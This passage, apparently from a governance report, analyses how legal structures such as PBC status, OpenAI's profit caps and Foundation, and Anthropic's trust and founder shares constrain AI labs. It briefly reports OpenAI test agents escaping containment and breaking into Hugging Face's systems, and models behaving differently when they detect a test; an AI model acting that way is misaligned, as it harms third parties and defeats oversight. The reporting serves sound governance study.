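Danone kept its legal form after removing Faber, which shows that a legal purpose doesn't protect the leader most committed to it. His removal doesn't prove that investors rejected the mission, because poor results and his holding two jobs gave them ordinary reasons to want a new leader. A lab's investors could likewise leave its charter alone and push for a chief executive who interprets it differently, although the founders' votes make this hard at Anthropic.

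Veeva, which makes software for drug companies and went public in 2013, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in February 2021. About 99% of the votes its shareholders cast were in favor, so stock-market investors don't always resist the form. But Veeva was profitable and growing, and its shareholders gave up very little by agreeing to its stated purpose, which was to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs.

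xAI's case shows how quietly a private company can drop its commitment. The company became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after it was incorporated, and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Its lawyers were still describing it to a court as a benefit corporation a year later. News of the change came out only in August 2025.

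On paper, Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* described a yearly outside assessment and a public report. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it dropped its benefit corporation status, but there is no public evidence that the new investors asked for the change. Musk controlled the company and may not have wanted the paperwork. A listed company could hardly drop the status in secret, because it has to tell shareholders what they are voting on.

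None of the four cases involves a listed Delaware PBC whose shareholders pressed it to abandon a costly purpose. Etsy and Danone come closest, and at both companies investors got what they wanted through the board, without going to court.

### What researchers have found about PBCs

Profit-seeking investors seem willing to fund PBCs. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) studied nearly 300 PBCs that had raised over $2.5 billion in total early-stage funding. Many of the investors were ordinary venture capital firms. However, the average of under $10 million per company is tiny by the standards of AI labs.

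Investors may not worry about a PBC's public benefit commitments because those commitments are so vague. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purpose statements of 30 of the most economically important PBCs and judged most of the statements too vague and aspirational to have legal force or to reliably constrain the company. Anthropic's purpose has the same weakness, since "responsibly" could describe delaying a release by three months or releasing tomorrow with extra monitoring.

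*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had published the reports their states required. Most of these companies were small and new, whereas a listed lab with a large legal department would presumably file on time. Researchers can't easily repeat the study in Delaware because PBCs there don't have to publish their statements.

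There is even less evidence on financial performance. Only a couple of dozen PBCs have listed, and several of the best known did so in 2020 or 2021, when investors were paying very high prices for young companies. Comparing their returns with the wider market's would mostly show the effect of those high starting prices.

### What legal scholars think of the form at AI labs

Weiss is skeptical of the labs' unusual structures in general. If ordinary directors can already take safety seriously, PBC status adds little. Unfamiliar structures could also put off the investors and staff that a responsible lab needs. This worry looks weak for the biggest labs, given how much Anthropic raised in its IPO. But investors may have paid so much because they agree with Weiss that PBC status adds little and don't expect it to cost them anything.

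Lévesque goes further, arguing that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, all end up choosing money over mission when the two conflict. That claim is too strong to cover every decision. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms at considerable cost, and in spring 2026 it held back its Mythos model from general release. However, both decisions came before the IPO, and an ordinary company with determined founders could also have made them.

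Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, is more hopeful, arguing that Anthropic's governance can protect its promise to be trustworthy but can't fulfill it alone. He worries most about monitoring. In scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the problem long before outsiders did, and an AI lab could find monitoring even harder. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test. Gadinis also told the Associated Press that the openness expected of a listed company could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure.

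Sarah Kreps of Cornell doubts that lab leaders will measure public benefit well. People who are sure their work is good for humanity may not ask the right questions about it. This is a serious problem for a PBC's duty to balance interests, because directors can use the company's public purpose to justify moving faster. If they believe their next model will help cure cancer, they can count an early release as a public benefit. They can also argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

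Tallarita's objection is about enforcement, which he argues detailed contracts won't solve. No contract can specify which chief executive to hire or how to weigh safety against revenue in an unforeseen situation. Because the board has to keep its discretion, he wants labs to give outsiders both the legal power and a strong incentive to hold the board to the mission. He admits that such an arrangement may be impossible to design.

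Delaware law allows modest steps in that direction. A PBC can commit in its charter to yearly public reports and certification by an outside body. It can also give up the default rule that a director who has no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith by failing to balance interests. Giving up that rule would expose directors to damages, which is probably why few companies would volunteer to do it.

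## Profit caps and nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI once had two defenses against profit-seeking investors that most public benefit corporations lack: a limit on how much each investor could earn, and a nonprofit in charge of the business. The limits ended in October 2025, after investors had set a new structure as a condition for billions of dollars in funding. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged any plan that took away that right.

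### The 2019 cap

A capped-profit structure limits each investor's total return to a fixed multiple of the money invested, and any profit above that goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI adopted one in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and employees' shares were capped too. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later investors to have lower caps.

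Under OpenAI's profit cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, TechCrunch calculated at the time. Some critics worried that OpenAI would become much like any other start-up. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft wasn't part of the first round, so its investment later that year was on different terms.

OpenAI also limited who could decide on payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the business, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors who wanted money early could not force the board to pay.

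### How a cap changes an investor's appetite for risk

An investor's total payout under a cap is the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(*s* × *V*, *m* × *I*),

where *V* is everything the company pays out, *s* is the investor's percentage of it, *I* is the sum invested and *m* is the cap.

The investor with $10 million in the company can receive at most $1 billion. Suppose the company can try something that is equally likely to multiply its value by 2.2 or cut it by 80%, which raises the value by 20% on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the company pays everyone immediately afterward.

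| Value of the stake if there were no cap | Payout without the gamble | Average payout with the gamble | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $120 million | Gamble |
| $500 million | $500 million | $550 million | Gamble |
| $900 million | $900 million | $590 million | Refuse |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $700 million | Refuse |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Indifferent |

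Far below the cap, the investor behaves like any other shareholder. The investor becomes cautious at about $556 million, because above that point they would bear all of a loss but get only part of a gain. This caution disappears once the company is so valuable that it could still pay the full $1 billion after an 80% fall.

A cap can even make an investor more careful about harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, the patient owner of a $100 billion lab would accept up to a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident for an extra $1 billion. If a cap let the owner keep only $100 million of that gain, the owner would accept at most a 0.1% chance, which is also the most society should accept.

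But an investor who has reached the cap wants the money soon. At a discount rate of 10%, $1 billion paid a year from now is worth about $909 million today. This investor would support a one-year pause only if it made the company much safer, for example by cutting the chance of losing everything from 10% to below 1%. So a cap makes investors dislike long delays as well as big gambles.

The nonprofit gets all profits above the caps, so if it cared only about money, it would want the company to take the gambles that capped investors refuse. The arrangement makes a lab more careful only if the nonprofit's directors don't pursue those profits.

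### Why the caps seldom mattered

OpenAI was losing money, so it had no profits to pay out, and its first investors were probably far below their cap of 100 times their investment for years. If they bought in at a $2 billion valuation (the real figure isn't public) and later share sales halved their percentage, their stake would have reached that cap only when OpenAI was worth $400 billion. OpenAI's valuation was $29 billion in 2023 and $300 billion in March 2025.

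Lower caps would have started to matter much sooner. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". An investor who bought at the $29 billion valuation with a fivefold cap would have reached the cap at $145 billion, ignoring dilution. In October 2024, a funding round valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Investors were therefore asking OpenAI to remove the caps at about the time some caps could have begun to affect behavior.

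OpenAI had already loosened the caps by then. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise them by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years. The change would also have made capped investors more patient, because their maximum payout would grow each year.

Microsoft probably gained a lot when the caps ended. Press reports in 2023 put its profit cap at about $92 billion. In the 2025 restructuring it received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025), with no limit on how much more it could make.

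### November 2023: firing a chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Legally, the board controlled the commercial company, owed its duty to the mission, and could not be voted out by shareholders. According to a summary OpenAI published, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for a committee of the new board, concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

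The directors couldn't enforce their decision to fire Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without it. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone.

Employees had a lot of money at stake because they were about to sell shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that investors began to withdraw from the deal and considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old valuation could expect roughly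 $2.8 million if Altman returned, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

Money wasn't everyone's motive, though. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. She later testified that she had feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (reported by Sarkariforms). Nobody has measured how many of the other signatories were thinking of their shares, their colleagues or the mission.

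The board's motives are also in dispute. WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire him, testified in 2026 that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what he was telling it. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also doubted that the nonprofit was providing meaningful oversight when the safety stakes were about to rise. Ilya Sutskever, another director who voted to fire Altman, had been considering his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

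These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Directors who meet only occasionally depend on the chief executive to tell them about safety problems, so losing trust in the chief executive would weaken their oversight even if no particular model worried them.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly betraying its charitable mission, but the trial didn't settle whether it had. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

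The episode is poor evidence that investors will overrule a safety decision, because the board's decision probably wasn't about safety. It is much better evidence that a board's legal powers can be useless if the staff and the main supplier refuse to cooperate. The directors also handled it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted hastily, gave important partners no warning and didn't expect to destabilize the company. A board that published a worrying test result and postponed one model would be asking far less of its staff, and might well succeed.

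### Money on condition of a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. Before the deal, Reuters had reported that the valuation depended on removing the profit cap.

That December, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. Not For Private Gain recounts that the nonprofit would have received shares and done only charitable work, in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would no longer have controlled the company.

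Former employees, Nobel laureates and many California nonprofits objected to OpenAI's restructuring plans in the spring of 2025, but they wanted different things. Fortune reported that one coalition focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it was giving up, while a group that included former employees wanted it to keep control of the company. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the nonprofit already approved whatever the company wanted, and called for it to be dissolved and its assets given to new charities.

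OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control that May. It still defended its conduct, telling California's attorney general that it was complying fully with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

SoftBank's funding terms kept pressure on OpenAI to restructure in some form. SoftBank had said it could halve its planned $40 billion funding round if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025. The $20 billion at risk was three times the October 2024 round. SoftBank reportedly approved the final $22.5 billion of its own investment a few days before the restructuring closed, on the condition that it went through (SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025)).

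| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board | Company's own board | Company's own board, appointed by the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, number undecided | 26% of the company, with rights to more |
| Safety decisions | Mission before profit | Balanced against shareholders' interests | Mission only |

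OpenAI's restructuring is the best-documented case of investors changing how an AI lab works by controlling new funding. OpenAI was private at the time, and its investors included a long-standing technology group as well as venture funds, so investors can have this influence without a stock-market listing or short holding periods. But it isn't clear how much pressure they had to apply. OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want a structure that made fundraising easier, and they argued that donations and capped profits couldn't cover the cost of building advanced AI.

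Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends partly on how successful OpenAI becomes. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing until the company had paid out that much. It would have done better than with a 26% stake only if total payouts exceeded about $1.35 trillion. If payouts reached $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the caps but $2.6 trillion from its shares. The restructuring gave the nonprofit money sooner, in exchange for most of the gains if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy.

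David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. When a lawyer for Microsoft asked whether a lack of money prevented the nonprofit from doing anything, given its stake worth about $200 billion, Schizer answered that it could have had more.

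### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation's power over OpenAI comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that can vote for directors.

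Directors must also consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Unlike an ordinary PBC's directors, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. In the example where a risky release would bring shareholders $500 million and cost everyone else $4.5 billion, the directors could not count the $500 million.

The board could get around the rule in two ways. Because nobody has published a definition of "safety and security", it might treat a shorter testing period as an ordinary product decision. It could also argue, as the board of any PBC could, that a quick release serves the mission.

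The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is direct evidence that a lab's legal structure can slow a commercial release. The evidence is limited, however, because outsiders don't know which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A short delay to a minor model would reveal little about whether investors would tolerate a costly one.

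Unlike an ordinary PBC, OpenAI also has a public enforcer, California's attorney general, who can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end it alone. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

However, the agreement doesn't stop the Foundation's board from giving up that right by surrendering the Class N shares. Nonprofit control will therefore survive an IPO only as long as the Foundation's directors want to keep it.

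### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. Ellen Aprill, who studies nonprofit law, said that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (quoted in Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Not For Private Gain noted that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

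The attorneys general had expected some overlap between the two boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that the nonprofit have, within a year, at least two directors who serve only on its board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline.

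Christiano is an unusually independent choice. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, then founded a nonprofit research group and advised the US government on testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low.

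He and Kolter can still lose a vote of the full Foundation board by nine to two. They may have more influence through the committee, which can ask for evidence and delay a release while it waits. But its members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the decision to release a model starts with Altman or someone he designates, so the committee has to know enough to object.

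An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much can go wrong before a lab decides whether to release a model. During tests, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

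The Foundation's wealth gives its directors another reason to care about OpenAI's valuation. Its OpenAI shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about 400 times what it gave away that year. The mission-only rule should stop directors from counting this loss in a safety decision, because it is a loss to a shareholder. But they could tell themselves that more money for grants would advance the mission.

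The coalition EyesOnOpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations fall, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Diversifying would also make the directors less dependent on the company they oversee. The Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the company's board.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, also wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's planned IPO. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), asked the regulator to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure. They noted that no independent appraiser had confirmed the 26% stake was a fair price, so a court might order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares. They also reported that California's attorney general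 had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

Their appeal is an opinion piece from campaigners, but its point about valuation is reasonable. When California agreed not to object, it relied on information from OpenAI, including the company's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. But the letter could end up weakening the Foundation. If investors start to see the Foundation's power as a danger to their money, they will pay less for the shares, and OpenAI's managers will have more reason to ask the Foundation to give up that power.

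### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The Harvard Law Review chapter applies Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift to AI labs. It argues that the main danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes and whom the company can't do without, rather than from scattered shareholders. A fund that dislikes a decision can only complain or sell its shares, while researchers can leave and a cloud provider can withhold computing power.

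The chapter explains the November 2023 crisis well, although its account of what happened inside the company is admittedly speculative. It is less convincing when it calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent", because in the two years after the crisis investors helped remove the profit caps by attaching conditions to their funding. They did so without organizing a walkout or cutting off access to computing power.

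To reduce the danger from staff, the chapter suggests giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But it acknowledges that shares usually vest within a few years, so they can't restrain a researcher whose work might cause a disaster ten years later. Another idea is for a lab to issue low-interest debt that turns into shares if the lab abandons its mission, so existing owners would lose part of the company if they pushed it off course. Few investors would accept low interest for the sake of the mission, however, and a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars would soon run out of them.

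### Companies owned by foundations

Nonprofit control of a large business is rare in the United States but common in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg, Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares but has about 77% of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is similar in size, at 26%.

Danish evidence suggests that foundations are patient owners. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations kept their stakes in Danish companies for longer than other owners did, and that their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Low debt matters because the studies of workplace injuries found that companies with more debt became more dangerous.

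Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards. But such companies also seem to do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as the owners, and the OpenAI board that fired Altman was apparently too remote to predict how staff and Microsoft would react. Directors probably need to know the business well without having a personal stake in its growth.

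The comparison has limits. Danish foundations mostly control mature, profitable companies, often because a founder gave them the shares, while OpenAI still needs enormous sums from outsiders. The foundations that lasted are also easier to study than the ones that failed. And the research measures performance and survival rather than harm to the public, which patient ownership alone doesn't prevent.

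A foundation can be impatient too. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to ignore the stock market for years, but it chose to push for faster change at Novo Nordisk. In May 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company announced that its chief executive would leave, citing the falling price as one reason. It announced about 9,000 job cuts in September. The chair and six other directors then left after disagreeing with the Foundation about how quickly to change the board, and the Foundation's own chair took over.

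## Anthropic's trust and founder shares: who can overrule whom

Investors who buy Anthropic's stock can't choose its managers or block its plans, even if they all vote together. The seven founders control the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. This arrangement protects Anthropic well against impatient shareholders but does less to restrain the founders, who could apparently change the trust if enough employees agreed.

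### Five classes of shares

Anthropic described the same five classes in its October prospectus and in the final version:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and most earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
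| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares make up about an eighth of the company and a fifth of all Class A shares, and they raise the founders' share of the general vote to roughly 61%. If the founders give away 80% of their shares as planned, they would still have about 52% of the vote, but only 2.5% of the profits. Selling more stock to the public won't change this much, because new Class A shares don't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

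The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two would be a majority and could control the general vote of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

That vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, although Zinner notes that one of the four needs an additional approval.

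The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the founders' new extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the plan copied an arrangement at Palantir, the data-analysis company.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares, so it can give away money but can't influence the company as the OpenAI Foundation can.

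### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The trust would at first choose one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of the charter, quotes the deadline for reaching three as May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

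The trust filled its board seats slowly. In 2024 it chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and in 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on April 14, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

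That majority lasted 38 days. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Kreps left on May 22 and his seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break most ties. Anthropic was preparing its IPO and the founders' new voting share during these months, so the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others on either.

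Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. A fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

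Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, so three of them can decide who joins. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. This gives her a chance to object early, but not a veto. Nasdaq would normally expect independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

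### A hedge fund demands faster releases

If a hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to release models sooner bought $5 billion of its stock at $121 a share, the fund would have about a quarter of one percent of the general vote. It could propose candidates for the three seats that shareholders fill, but the founders could defeat those candidates with their special share alone.

The fund could win only if the founders split, because Class A shareholders would then decide. But the shares the public bought in the IPO make up only about 14% of Class A, less than the founders own personally, so the fund would also have to win over staff and earlier investors. Even then, it would face four directors chosen by the trust.

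Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share structure with that of the New York Times Company, which gives ordinary shareholders slightly more power. The Sulzberger family controls most of the Times's board seats, but ordinary shareholders elect about a third. In 2008, two hedge funds with a large stake used this right to obtain two seats. At Anthropic, the founders would decide who got those seats.

### A takeover bid arrives

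A bidder that spent about $740 billion on every Class A share the founders don't own would have only 39% of the general vote and control no board seats. A merger normally needs approval from a majority of the board and then a majority of the shareholder vote, so the trust's directors could block it in the board vote and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. The law on public benefit corporations also allows the directors to refuse a higher price for the sake of the company's public purpose.

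The structure would do little to stop a sale that both groups wanted. If Anthropic ran short of money and a chip supplier offered to rescue it, the founders and four directors could accept even if the other shareholders objected. The charter before the IPO required that the trust get advance notice if a majority of the shares was about to change hands, or if Anthropic planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then try to block the deal through their directors.

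### The trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees can't fire Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who could then remove him by four votes to three. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who were willing.

The trust needs all four seats to change the company's leadership. With one empty, as in the summer of 2026, the vote could be three to three. A motion without a majority would normally fail, even though Amodei probably could not break the tie himself, since the rule in force before the IPO excluded a chief executive with a conflict of interest. The additional approval that Zinner mentions for the fourth seat is therefore important, because whoever gives it could withhold it during a dispute, which might leave the trust unable to change the leadership.

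Winning the vote to dismiss Amodei might not be enough. The founders could keep him on the board, because their shares let them elect three directors. The company would also need its staff to stay, and in 2023 pressure from OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal within days. Anthropic's trustees would be in a stronger position if they could show employees a specific safety decision that the trustees objected to. OpenAI's board never did this.

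### Founders and employees want to change the trust

In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June still listed this as a weakness, because it meant investors could end the trust, but rated Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's.

The IPO seems to have moved much of this power from investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. Before the offering, Business Standard described the employees' special shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. According to Stokel-Walker, a change would still need substantial agreement from several parties.

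This is good protection against a hedge fund, but it is less reassuring if the pressure comes through employees' pay. Employees held an estimated $232 billion of stock at the time of the IPO, so few people gain or lose more from the share price. If the trust's directors held back a model for a year and the price halved, the employees whose votes could help weaken the trust would lose about $116 billion.

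But staff may care more about safety than outside investors do, and many joined Anthropic because of it. They could refuse to help founders remove a troublesome trust. Nobody knows which of these motives would be stronger, because the employees have never had to vote on such a question.

### The founders leave

Once the founders' special share disappears, Class A shareholders will elect three directors on their own, which would give impatient investors real votes for the first time. Class N shares that business partners had sold to unrelated buyers would generally carry votes too, because they become Class A.

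The trust would still elect a majority of the board, and its share does not expire. Anthropic also plans to divide the board at that point into three groups with three-year terms. If each group contained one of the shareholders' seats, an activist would need three annual meetings to win them all, and the activist's directors would still be outnumbered four to three.

Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust's weaknesses would then matter much more than they do now. If the trust's special share also went away, ordinary shareholders would presumably elect all the directors, who would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose.

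### Criticisms of the trust

The oldest complaint is that outsiders couldn't check the trust's powers. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. It found the voting thresholds for changing the trust and nothing alarming. It considered this a small point in Anthropic's favor, but all of its earlier concerns still stood in some form.

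In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to choose certain directors. The prospectus answered many questions about the trust, including how trustees get their positions. Anthropic defended the override by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. That is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes, but the override also makes the trust weakest when it disagrees with everyone else.

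Another complaint is that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called selecting five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Turnover has weakened the founders' direct influence, because only one of the trustees they originally chose remains and the trustees now pick their own colleagues. But one-year terms create a different problem, because a majority of the trustees can decline to renew the term of a colleague they find too confrontational.

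The trust has also lost its specialists in AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted in 2026 that the trustees seemed well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less so to judge whether people might lose control of AI. Two of the first five trustees had worked on such risks: Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

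The remaining trustees have some concern about the danger. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires good judgement of people more than technical skill. But they would need to understand what a director missed to know when that director had failed.

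The trust's most serious limitation is that it has no power over individual releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice. Frazier said he hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to leave the decision on a dangerous model to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release directly.

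Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. A board can normally overrule its managers on a model release even if no rule mentions releases. Narasimhan also comes from the drug industry, where companies can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the tests. The arrangement could work if managers tell the committee about a problem before the release and the committee is prepared to act on it.

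### What unequal votes do to a company

Unequal voting shares have become common. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, which might explain the whole difference, so these returns don't show that the votes helped.

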